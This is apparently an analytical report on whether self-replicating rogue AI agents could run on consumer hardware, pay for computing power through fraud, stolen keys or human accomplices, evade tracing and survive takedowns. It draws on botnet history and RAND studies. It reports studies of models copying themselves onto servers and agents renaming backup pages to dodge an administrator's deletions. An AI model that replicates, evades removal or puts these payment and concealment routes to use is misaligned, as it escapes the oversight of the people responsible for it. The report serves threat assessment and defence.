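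The figures for GLM-5 come from a user's report in XAGI Labs' *new Gemini 3 Deep Think, Anthropic $30B @ $380B, GPT-5.3-Codex Spark*, in which the model took up about 419 GB of memory. One report is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model of this size can run at a useful speed outside a data centre. Very few people own a desktop computer with that much memory, so such machines could host an agent but not a large population of copies.

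GLM-5.2 has 29 times as many parameters as the model on the television boxes. The real gap is probably smaller, because a model with 100 or 200 billion parameters might be enough to pass the test. If the size needed for the task halved every four months, a 29-fold gap would close in about 19 months, and a fivefold gap in a little over nine.

Anthropic's projection for the end of 2026 implies that it will close sooner, at least for models of around 30 billion parameters. The projection extends the past improvement of small models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability that combines many benchmarks. As of 5 December, the projection has almost four weeks left to run and is neither confirmed nor refuted. A high enough score on the index would not confirm that implication, because small models can do well on benchmarks made up of short questions and still fail at a task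 with hundreds of steps. A convincing test would have a small model complete the whole process without help from a larger one.

In May, Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion parameters, broke into a server and set up a working copy of itself in a third of the Palisade runs in which it didn't refuse. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic found in October that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer still struggled to complete the process reliably. The two results are compatible, because a success rate of one in three isn't reliable, and the tests were also quite different. Palisade divided the work between two agents, so neither had to keep track of the whole task, and its targets had data-centre processors on which installing a model is routine.

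The same study's clearest comparison of progress at a fixed size is between Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the same number of parameters. The older model never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while the newer one did so in 4 of 31. That difference could be luck, since if the two models were equally good, all four successes would go to the newer one about one time in 12. The share of runs in which the model took control of the server rose from 36% to 81%, which is harder to attribute to luck.

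Whether the floor and ceiling have crossed therefore depends on the machine. Air and colleagues cite a threshold from the research group Epoch AI of 40 billion parameters for models that the best consumer graphics cards can run. Qwen3.6-27B fits comfortably within that. It ran on a data-centre processor in the study, and compressing it for a gaming computer might make it less reliable. Even so, the floor and ceiling seem close to meeting for gaming computers as poorly defended as Palisade's targets. The owner would have a good chance of noticing, since a model that fills most of the graphics memory would slow down every game.

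Models of similar size could run at very different speeds on television boxes. Qwen3.6-27B is about as large as Gemma4-26B-A4B, but it uses all of its parameters for every token instead of about 4 billion of them. If speed fell in proportion, the 15 boxes would produce about 5,000 tokens a day, and a million-token task would take 200 days. Even if small models become capable enough by the time Anthropic projects, a capable model could still be too slow on this hardware to do much.

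The speed limit is the easier of the two to get round, because an agent doesn't need to reason about everything. Tom's Hardware suggests using conventional code for the routine work and using the model only when something unexpected happens. If code could replace nine-tenths of the reasoning in a million-token task, the 15 boxes running Gemma4-26B-A4B would finish in three days instead of 30. But defenders could then write a signature for the code, as they do for ordinary malware.

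The Indian Express quotes Anthropic's view that a realistic worst case would be a swarm of different models on different kinds of hardware. Such a swarm could keep its most capable models on a few powerful machines and run everything else on cheap devices. It could also use stolen accounts with model providers while they lasted. Anthropic thinks later, faster replicators might be effective "API key thieves". Providers and the owners of the powerful machines could then remove most of the swarm's ability to plan, even if the television boxes stayed infected.

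## Paying for computing power without being traced

An agent that can't break into a machine powerful enough to run its model could rent one. Sceptics think the payment would expose it, because hosts usually ask for a name and the agent would have to get the money from somewhere. The risk of exposure depends on the size of the bill. A few hundred dollars a week could come from almost anywhere, but a few hundred million a year is hard to obtain or spend without anyone asking questions.

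### What a month of computing costs

Nvidia's H100 is a convenient unit because several firms publish its rental price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures for mid-October: $2.74 an hour for completed rentals from specialised cloud companies, and a median of $3.53 for advertised offers. With 730 hours in a month, the bill looks like this:

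| H100s rented | A month at $2.74 an hour | A month at $3.53 an hour | A year at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20,000 | $26,000 | $240,000 |
| 1,000 | $2 million | $2.6 million | $24 million |
| 100,000 | $200 million | $258 million | $2.4 billion |

The last row is only a rough guide, because large orders are priced differently. In IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, Elon Musk says rents are rising for large blocks of chips with fast networking, and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 where network speed matters little. Agents that each fit on one or two chips don't need a fast network between them, so they would rent in the cheaper part of the market.

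Money isn't always enough to get chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s without a fixed contract as sold out from February to April 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers who already had such chips kept them even as prices rose. A new customer with no trading history would presumably have struggled to get any.

When chips are available to rent, a little money buys a lot of inference. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that running an open-weight model on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the hardware is always busy. A million-token task that would take 15 television boxes a month to finish could therefore cost less than 35 cents. A single agent would pay far more per token, because it couldn't keep a chip busy and an H100 costs $66 a day even when idle. A few dozen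 agents sharing a chip would pay much closer to Ornn's figures.

### Whether fraud could cover the bill

METR argued in 2024 that rogue agents could initially pay for computing power with money from cybercrime, and that no decisive barrier would stop them from multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people. One of its examples was business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades a company to send money to the wrong account.

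This kind of fraud is large enough. IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, lists losses of $3 billion from it in 2025, second only to investment fraud, and SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* puts the figure at $3.046 billion. If agents took 5% of that, they would have $152 million a year, enough to rent about 6,300 H100s continuously. At Ornn's costs, the same money would run between 119,000 and 348,000 copies of an agent, if each wrote 10 million tokens a day. Arithmetically, METR's premise therefore holds for thousands of agents, though 5% of this one kind of fraud would not pay for millions.

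Criminals keep less than their victims lose, because banks recall some payments and accomplices take a share. Agents would also have to compete with the criminals who already do this. If agents kept a fifth of the $152 million, they could still rent about 1,270 H100s. The FBI's total covers only the losses that victims reported to it.

A stronger objection is that a large bill requires many victims. At $50,000 per victim, paying for ten H100s would require about five successful frauds a year, 1,000 would require 480, and 100,000 would require 48,000. If each fraud had a 1% chance of leading investigators to the agent's hosting, an agent with ten chips would have a 95% chance of going a year without being traced, while one with 1,000 would have less than a 1% chance. The 1% is only an illustration, and an agent that kept its accounts separate might lose only some of its chips each time it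 was traced, but it would still have to risk exposure more often as its spending grew.

### Where someone checks a name

Large cloud companies ask customers who they are, limit how much a new account can use, and look for signs of fraud. When a customer pays by card, the bank can decline an unusual purchase, and a cardholder who notices one can dispute it, which leaves the host unpaid and gives it a reason to close the account. Ee and colleagues cite 2025 tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents could find their way around cloud providers' websites but struggled with the identity checks. Ee and colleagues expect agents to get better at passing them. Long-term contracts are generally open only to vetted companies that can pass credit and export-control checks.

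Banks also have to verify their customers' identities, and an agent is not a legal person, so a human or a company has to hold the account. This matters for METR's example because most of the money from business email fraud moves by wire transfer, as CyberScoop reports. Banks can often stop the money if victims report the fraud quickly. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team took up about 3,000 fraud cases involving $848 million, and banks put a hold on $562 million (66%). The rate for all fraud would be much lower, since the team takes up cases where banks may still be able to stop the payment.

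Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without giving a name. But most blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments, are public and permanent, so anyone can follow money from one address to the next. Exchanges in most large markets must identify their customers, so investigators who trace money to an exchange can ask whose account it is in. Companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze their tokens at a given address. Nobody can do this with bitcoin or ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, because neither has an issuer.

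The United States now requires a licence when a data centre gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, which would cost $1.5 million a month to rent.

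The rule is about countries, and most customers will never need a licence. It could still make large anonymous rentals harder, because data centres must look into who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that chip suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

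### Following the Bybit money

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. They had tampered with the software Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the theft looked like a routine transaction and the staff authorised it. Five days later, the FBI said North Korea was responsible.

The stolen money moved in public view, but very few people could stop it. The hackers laundered $160 million within 48 hours, according to figures cited by Ee and colleagues, and within weeks had converted most of the ether into bitcoin. The largest early recovery, about $43 million, was of a token that its operators could take back. The exchange eXch refused Bybit's request to block the funds. German police seized eXch's servers and €34 million in cryptocurrency at the end of April, ten weeks after the theft.

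By then, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, had reported that about 69% of the money was still traceable, 28% had "gone dark", and less than 4%, or roughly $55 million, was frozen. The frozen share was far below the FBI's 66%, though the two figures cover very different cases. Banks can stop a payment, whereas most of the people tracing the Bybit money could only see where it had gone.

The money was still less useful because it could be traced, since any exchange that checks where deposits come from should refuse it. The thieves were also an experienced state group with people to help them cash out, and an agent working alone would not have that help. The agent might not need to cash out, though, because some hosts accept cryptocurrency directly. Ee and colleagues think such hosts are among the easiest places for an agent to buy computing power, but the one they describe in most detail advertised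 only hundreds of H100s.

### When tracing comes too late

Nobody can take back computing power that an agent has already used, though police can sometimes return stolen money. If a host learns in March that a customer paid with stolen funds in January, it can close the account, but the agent has already had two months of inference. If tracing took ten weeks, about as long as the German police took to act against eXch, an agent with ten H100s would have used $46,000 worth of computing power, enough for at least 130 billion tokens at Ornn's costs.

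A human accomplice can delay discovery for much longer by lending an agent a real identity. The closest precedent is North Korea's remote IT workers. Ee and colleagues say these workers got jobs at more than 320 companies, using AI tools to get hired and to do much of the work. They relied on people in the United States to receive and connect their company laptops. One helper in Arizona hosted laptops at her home for about three years, in a scheme that brought in more than $17 million. At current prices, that income would have rented more than 230 H100s for three years. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

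This is probably the best evidence that an operation of moderate size can last for years under borrowed names. It also shows the risk of relying on people, because the helper went to prison and the investigation exposed the companies and identities involved. Accomplices can also become suspicious, steal the equipment or, as Ee and colleagues point out, blackmail the agent by threatening to turn it off. An agent that wanted to grow would presumably need more accomplices.

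### Computing power that someone else pays for

Stealing computing power leaves no payment to trace. GajShield, a security company, reports that attackers stole an API key belonging to METR and used about $600,000 worth of AI credits, enough to rent 300 H100s for a month. It cites the case as a warning against careless authentication on experimental tools. METR studies how agents might acquire resources and lists monitoring for signs of attack among its security principles (METR, 2026), so organisations that think less about the risk may well be easier to steal from.

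Sceptics can answer that stolen computing power still costs its owner money, which gives the owner a reason to notice. A company that spends $1 million a month on cloud services might overlook ten stolen H100s for months, because they would add about 2% to its bill, but a thousand would triple it. Cloud companies also look for sudden jumps in use and for accounts that rent such chips when they normally don't.

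If the owner runs the machines directly, the signs of unauthorized use are heat, electricity use and slower work. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so ten use about as much power as a few kitchen ovens, while 100,000 would need 70 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 58,000 American homes. Ee and colleagues are particularly concerned about universities and national laboratories, which have a lot of computing power and often weaker security than companies. But researchers there often queue for chips, so if several hundred chips were always busy, someone would probably ask who was using them.

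An agent could spread the cost so thinly that no owner noticed, as on hijacked household devices, but those supply very little computing power.

### The scale at which tracing starts to matter

Tracing probably becomes a serious constraint somewhere between 100 and 1,000 H100s, or $200,000 to $2 million a month. The Arizona scheme lasted three years and could have paid for more than 230. The American rule sets its threshold at about 750. At 1,000, an agent funded by fraud would need more than one new victim a day, and one using stolen accounts would add $2 million a month to other people's bills. These figures come from different settings, so the range is a rough judgement. Below that range, an agent would still face identity checks, but one stolen account or one willing accomplice might get it past them.

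Renting 100,000 H100s for a year would cost the equivalent of 79% of the losses from business email fraud reported to the FBI in 2025. Few companies own that many chips in one place, so investigators would have a short list of owners to ask. An agent could instead rent the chips through 1,000 accounts, with 100 chips on each. If hosts closed each account after two months on average, the agent would have to open 500 new ones every month, each with a plausible customer and a source of money. Even if no single discovery could shut the agent down, it would have to keep replacing accounts, and it would have more to replace as it grew.

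This makes payment a better argument against large agents than against long-lived ones. The argument may also weaken over time, because it depends on how much an agent can do with a few dozen chips. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, says in Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) that token prices have fallen by nearly 60% since May. Rents for older chips rose over the same period, so for now most of the saving goes to agents that buy tokens from a provider, which can cut them off.

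## Removing an intruder once it is found

Detecting an intruder shortens its stay only if somebody then removes it. Defenders have removed some worms and botnets within days, while others survived for years after they were widely known. These cases give a rough base rate for persistence without AI. They are an imperfect guide, because people ran most of the botnets and did the adapting that an AI agent might do for itself.

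### Two worms cut off from their makers

The Morris worm infected roughly 6,000 computers in November 1988 and had almost disappeared within a week. Its author had no way of sending it new instructions, so defenders had no command channel to cut off. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm overnight and circulated fixes for the flaws it used. It existed only in a computer's working memory, so a restart removed it, and the fixes prevented reinfection. Nearly every infected machine also had an administrator who wanted to restore it to service, and the worm did not return.

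Conficker began to spread in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, and at its peak it had infected an estimated 9 million to 15 million computers. Each infected computer generated a new list of web addresses daily and checked them for instructions. A coalition of companies, researchers and internet registries worked out the lists in advance, then registered or blocked the addresses before Conficker's makers could use them. The makers responded in March 2009 with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, so the coalition had to enlist the registries of more than 100 national domains.

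The blocking mostly worked, but it left the worm on the computers. The coalition had no legal right to alter strangers' machines, and many owners who had ignored the patch in 2008 never installed it. About half a million machines still carried Conficker ten years later. Its makers seem to have abandoned it after using some of the computers to send spam and sell fake antivirus software in April 2009.

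The coalition's method of cutting software off from its makers works only against software that needs orders. A self-hosting agent could decide for itself what to do next, so losing contact would not leave it stuck in the same way.

### Botnets that people rebuilt

Mirai spread in 2016 by trying 64 common factory-set logins on home devices. It infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and had over 600,000 at its peak that November, according to a 2017 study summarised in DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). Three Americans later pleaded guilty to creating it, but one of them had already published the source code. VPN Central's *Mirai-based botnets are getting bigger, faster, and more useful to cybercriminals* explains that other criminals used the code to build new botnets, including Aisuru. Mirai's family is still very active ten years on. Cloudflare (2026), which shields websites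 from attack, attributed to it 46.5% of the network-level attack traffic it blocked between July and September. Arresting Mirai's creators did not remove the published code from circulation, and arresting the creators of an open-weight model would not remove its published weights either.

Police came closer to a complete removal with Emotet, which began in 2014 as software for stealing bank logins and grew into a business that sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers. American prosecutors counted 1.6 million infected computers over the previous nine and a half months. German police used the captured servers to send those machines an update that deleted Emotet in April.

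However, most of the people behind Emotet seem to have stayed free. In November 2021 another gang's botnet began installing a new version of Emotet, which had infected about 130,000 computers by March 2022. That is about 35,000 a month, compared with nearly 170,000 a month before the takedown. So a very thorough operation stopped Emotet for ten months, and it then returned at perhaps a fifth of its old pace.

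The takedown of Rapper Bot in August 2025 had a worse side effect, because it let rival criminals take over the infected devices. Bitdefender reports that this botnet for hire had been running since at least 2021 on tens of thousands of devices. When investigators raided the Oregon home of its alleged operator, he switched off its attack functions and handed over control, according to SQ Magazine. The devices remained as easy to break into as before. In *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025), a Google engineer describes rival criminals scrambling to seize up to 95,000 freed machines "as fast as possible". The Aisuru botnet took more than a quarter of them and went on to launch some of the largest attacks ever recorded.

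Krebs on Security (2025) notes that before the raid, Aisuru seemed to shrink while Rapper Bot was growing. Botnets compete for the same neglected devices, so removing one can make room for another. An AI agent that ran on such devices would have to compete for them too, which would limit its growth, but it could also grow after a takedown of a rival.

### The action of March 2026

Krebs on Security (2026) dates the Aisuru botnet to late 2024 and says it seeded Kimwolf in October 2025, a variant that could reach devices behind a home network's protection. Most of Kimwolf's devices were cheap television boxes. Defenders tried for months to cut both botnets off from their control servers. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) cites a count by the network company Lumen of more than 550 control servers blocked in four months. The operators still had an estimated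 two million devices or more.

On 19 March 2026 the United States seized domains and servers belonging to four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canada and Germany acted against their alleged operators. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026) says the four had infected more than three million devices. The operators used these devices to knock websites offline with floods of traffic, and rented them to others for the same purpose. Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands.

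A version of Kimwolf designed to survive such seizures was already in circulation. Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7* says that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found it on 3 February and that its developers were responding to takedowns in December 2025. The new version looks up its control servers in a directory on a public blockchain, where no company can cancel the entry. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that in May police arrested a Canadian alleged to run the botnet, but that it is unclear whether the original developers made the new version.

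The seizures' effect on attacks is unclear. Cloudflare blocked 130 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, which ended shortly after the seizures, and 805 in the second. The increase need not mean that the botnets had regrown, because attackers were also turning to methods that bounce traffic off other people's servers. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, still almost twice the first-quarter figure. Cloudflare thinks the fall may reflect the March seizures, in which case the benefit took more than three months to appear. New Mirai-type botnets had emerged in the meantime.

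Kimwolf's developers took at most about two months to redesign it after the December takedowns. An AI agent might do similar work in hours, which is probably the most worrying comparison in the record. But seizing a botnet's servers usually leaves its human operators free to start again. If the operator is an AI agent whose model runs on those servers, the seizure also removes the operator, unless it has working copies elsewhere.

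AI agents have already adjusted to a human who was removing their work, though on a very small scale. DoNews describes an investigation, published in September 2026, of about 18,000 posts on a public German-language wiki. The investigators believe that OpenAI's agents wrote the posts to share test answers. When an administrator began deleting the pages, one agent noticed that the deletions seemed to be in alphabetical order and gave its backup pages names starting with "ZZZ" so that they would be deleted last. Over the next few days, the administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The administrator would have had to work four times as fast to keep the number of pages steady by deletion alone, but stopping the agents at OpenAI would also have stopped new pages from appearing.

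### Duration and damage

The longest-lived cases were not the most destructive. NotPetya did more damage in about a day than Emotet did in more than six years.

| Case | Largest size | Time active | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | About 6,000 computers | Days | $100,000 to $10 million |
| NotPetya | At least tens of thousands of computers | About a day for most of the damage | About $10 billion |
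| Conficker | 9–15 million computers | More than ten years | Mostly the cost of cleaning up |
| Mirai | Over 600,000 devices | Months, with descendants still active | Hours of outages at large websites |
| Emotet | 1.6 million computers in under ten months | More than six years, then a smaller revival | Up to $2.5 billion |
| Android television botnet | Over 10 million devices | About two years | Fraudulent clicks on advertisements |
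| Aisuru and Kimwolf | Over 2 million devices | More than a year before the March 2026 action | Tens of thousands of dollars for some victims |

The damage figures are rough. The Emotet figure comes from Ukrainian police, and an often-quoted estimate for Conficker reaches $9.1 billion because it counts the time that governments, companies and individuals spent dealing with the worm. Even by that estimate, Conficker cost less than NotPetya, despite infecting far more computers and lasting thousands of times as long.

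NotPetya could do so much damage because it destroyed data instead of exploiting the machines it infected. In June 2017 it spread through company networks within hours and scrambled their files beyond recovery. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Removing the worm did not bring the files back, so a faster clean-up would have helped Maersk very little.

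Criminals who rent out a botnet need its devices to keep working. The operators of the Android television botnet used it for advertising fraud. Jacobs reports that it grew from 74,000 devices in 2023 to over 10 million in 2025, when Google told a court that it had dismantled the network. If the growth took two years, the botnet doubled about every three and a half months. Google also said that somebody could easily have used it for ransomware or to attack websites. The limited harm therefore reflects the operators' aims at least as much as their abilities. Conficker's makers likewise controlled millions of computers for a time and could presumably have ordered them to wipe their disks.

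This limits what we can infer from the table about an adversary that chooses how to use its time. The table does support sceptics who expect a long-lived agent to be mostly a nuisance, since most long-lived botnets have been. An agent that needed hijacked machines for its own inference would also have a reason not to wreck them. But it would lose that reason once it no longer needed them, and an intruder could stay quiet for a year and then spend a day destroying machines as NotPetya did.

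The attackers behind NotPetya had broken into the maker of a Ukrainian tax program and were sending out tampered updates by mid-April 2017, about ten weeks before they used the same route to release the worm. The worm needed no further control once released, but the long intrusion beforehand put it where it could do the most harm. Looking only at the day of the damage understates how much persistence mattered.

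### Why some intruders stay

Conficker and Kimwolf lasted partly because nobody was maintaining the infected machines. The manufacturer of a cheap television box may offer no updates, and the owner's internet provider has little reason to contact them. Police can sometimes clean such devices with a court's permission, but the result may not last. In December 2023 the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of U.S. office and home routers that were too old to receive security updates. Restarting one of these routers undid the FBI's protection and left it open to reinfection.

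Other intruders keep their control servers in countries where foreign court orders have no force. Unit 42 traced 22 of the new Kimwolf's addresses to a single network in Saint Petersburg. American police can ask network companies to block traffic to such servers, as Lumen had been doing, but they can't send anyone to unplug them. If the traffic is blocked, the operators only need to find new addresses, which cost little.

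A state can protect intruders much more thoroughly, because it can give them salaries, legal safety and replacement equipment. The group using those old routers was Volt Typhoon, which American agencies attribute to the Chinese government. In February 2024 the agencies said it had kept access to some American targets for at least five years. It had broken into energy, water, transport and communications networks, and the agencies believe it was preparing to disrupt them in a future conflict. China denies involvement. No publicly known blackout or water failure has resulted, so by the measure in the table Volt Typhoon has lasted for years and done almost nothing. It is still probably the most dangerous intruder discussed here, because whoever directs it can choose when to start causing damage.

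Salt Typhoon, which the same agencies also link to China, shows how hard removal becomes when defenders can't switch the system off. By the end of 2024 it had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. Officials said they could not predict when the companies would be rid of it, and advised people to use encrypted messages in the meantime. A phone company can't shut down its network for a month to rebuild it, because it carries emergency calls. The company has to search old and new equipment while the network keeps running, then close every way in at about the same time, because closing one and missing another would warn the intruder. The FBI said in August 2025 that the campaign had affected at least 200 American companies and reached 80 countries.

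An AI agent could use only some of these protections. Neglected household devices are available to anybody but can barely run a model. Hosting companies in uncooperative countries would probably accept an agent as a paying customer. An agent inside a hospital or phone network would automatically benefit from the owner's reluctance to shut systems down. A government would knowingly protect an agent only if it saw some advantage in doing so. State protection may be most likely to arise by accident, if a government lost control of its own agent and then hid the fact or refused to let foreign investigators near the machines.

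### Measures for the worst case

If copies of a dangerous agent were already running all over the world, cleaning one machine at a time would be too slow, so people tend to suggest drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers three that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and quickly. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer says that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work. The paper assumes an imminent catastrophe, since none of the three would make sense against a smaller threat such as a botnet of television boxes.

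The most violent option is to explode a nuclear warhead high above the ground. This creates an electromagnetic pulse, a brief, intense field that can produce damaging voltages in electronics below. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the field could induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long. Walls weaken the field, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts its strength by a factor of ten. Nobody knows how much modern equipment would fail, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse.

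Each warhead also covers less ground than people tend to imagine. A field of more than three-quarters of peak strength would reach about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering even a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 warheads,

with pauses between them to let the atmosphere recover. Other nuclear powers would see something that looked exactly like a first strike, and might answer it as one.

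Even if they held back, the pulse could hurt people more than it hurt the agent. It would probably damage power grids, and an agent with backups or shielded machines might recover while its opponents were without electricity and communications. Household electronics could suffer more than the agent's most valuable hardware, because the machines best able to run a large model are in data centres, whose construction may shield them well. As Vermeer points out, defenders who knew which data centres the agent was using could cut the power to those buildings instead.

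Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, and it would have quite different effects on different agents. An API-dependent agent would lose its model at once. A self-hosting agent would keep running wherever it had a complete copy, but would have trouble spreading or coordinating. The difficulty is that the internet has no main switch. Vermeer examines three ways to approximate one:

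- Large network companies could stop announcing the routes that tell traffic where to go. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable agent might find routes through smaller networks.
- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this is the easiest of the three to organise. Stored copies would keep most names working for about a day. After that people would struggle, but software that already had the numerical addresses would not need the names.
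- Engineers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables that cross the oceans. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and over 600 active or planned cables, as well as private links and satellites. Cutting the busiest would slow traffic severely without stopping it.

Shutting down the internet would not delete any copies of the agent. People would still have to find and remove them, and would have to organise that work without the internet. Payments, hospitals, traffic control and parts of the power system also depend on the internet, so the shutdown would cause serious harm well before the clean-up was finished.

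The remaining option is to use other software against the agent. Vermeer credits a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, with the idea of "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the agent needs. Another idea is a hunter program that enters infected machines and removes the agent. Either kind of program would have to be as good as the agent at breaking into computers. A hunter might also need so much independence to keep up with the agent that people could lose control of it too, and restrictions that kept it safe might make it too weak. The hunter's advantage would be computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the agent would have to scavenge for machines to run on.

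Each possibility has a modest precedent. Welchia, a worm released in 2003, deleted the Blaster worm and tried to install the missing Windows patch, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one belonging to the US Navy. The German police's update against Emotet went much better, but the police had already captured the control servers, so the update didn't require any break-ins or decisions.

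Vermeer considers hunter programs highly speculative but more likely to work than the other two measures, and suggests using them first, then restricting the internet, with the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because hunters need a working network to reach their targets. The paper concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't be effective against an AI that had already spread worldwide. However, it considers only what one country could do in a hurry, and deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating networks and cutting power to data centres. It notes that more options would be available if governments had agreed on a plan beforehand.

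### Who is behind the attack

Governments might not know at first that they were dealing with an AI agent. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND crisis exercise that tested this. Four groups of 11 to 14 people, 50 in all, played senior American officials advising the president. About a third were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. After the groups discussed a response, the game moved forward a week and they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

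The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government can't easily move forces against China while asking for its help, and if it guessed wrong, it would lose the week in which removal was easiest.

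The groups also doubted that the United States could shut down selected vehicles, robots and industrial systems even if it knew which ones to target. It has no complete list of them, private companies run most of them, and many come from abroad. Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. That opinion deserves limited weight because the scenario stipulated that the agents had already spread worldwide. The participants' comments on attribution depend less on that assumption, since they faced the same problem before anyone mentioned rogue AI.

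Some steps would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Hugging Face similarly cut off its intruders in July 2026, about a week before anyone identified them as OpenAI's agents. A company defending its own servers can identify the attacker later. All four groups in the exercise wanted a private government channel to China set up in advance, because after a large attack each country would have reason to suspect the other.

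## Whether AI-assisted defenders keep pace

Sceptics expect AI to speed up defenders as well as attackers, so an agent that adapts would face targets that also adapt. This is hard to test as a single claim because defence consists of several jobs: finding each flaw, writing a fix, installing it on every affected machine, and detecting and removing any intruder who gets in first. AI has made finding flaws about ten times faster for some organisations, but there is little sign so far that it has sped up the installation of fixes.

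### Finding flaws

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, teams built automated systems to find and fix software flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems in the 2025 final found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43, taking 45 minutes on average to produce a fix. Each completed task cost about $152. Elsewhere, DARPA reports that the systems found 86% of the flaws and fixed 68%, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. These percentages fit a total of 63 planted flaws rather than 70, and ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* gives 63 as the number of challenges.

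The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and fixed 11, all in Java programs. They fixed none of the six in C, the language of most operating systems and much network equipment.

AI has since found flaws in software that experts had studied for years. In 2025 Google had signs that attackers were preparing to use a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, but its analysts could not identify it. Techzine reports that Google's AI agent, Big Sleep, found the flaw in time. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the security company AISLE, whose AI system discovered all 12 flaws announced in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

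In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with a weaker model in an earlier version.

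These counts depend partly on how accurately the model rates its own findings. When people checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated as serious in open-source software, 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and serious. That is still accurate enough to be very useful. Google's experience suggests that the speed-up isn't limited to Anthropic's partners. SecurityWeek reports that Google used its Gemini model to help fix 1,072 flaws in two releases of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 combined. Per release, that is at least 11 times the earlier average.

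### Writing the fixes

Google could fix so many flaws because it owns Chrome's code and pays a large team to maintain it. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that other companies rely on, and they have to read each report, confirm the flaw is real and make sure a fix doesn't break something else.

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

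| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers have fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Still waiting | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes a day. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers are probably doing somewhat better than the table shows, because Anthropic can miss unannounced fixes, and 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check and may include false alarms.

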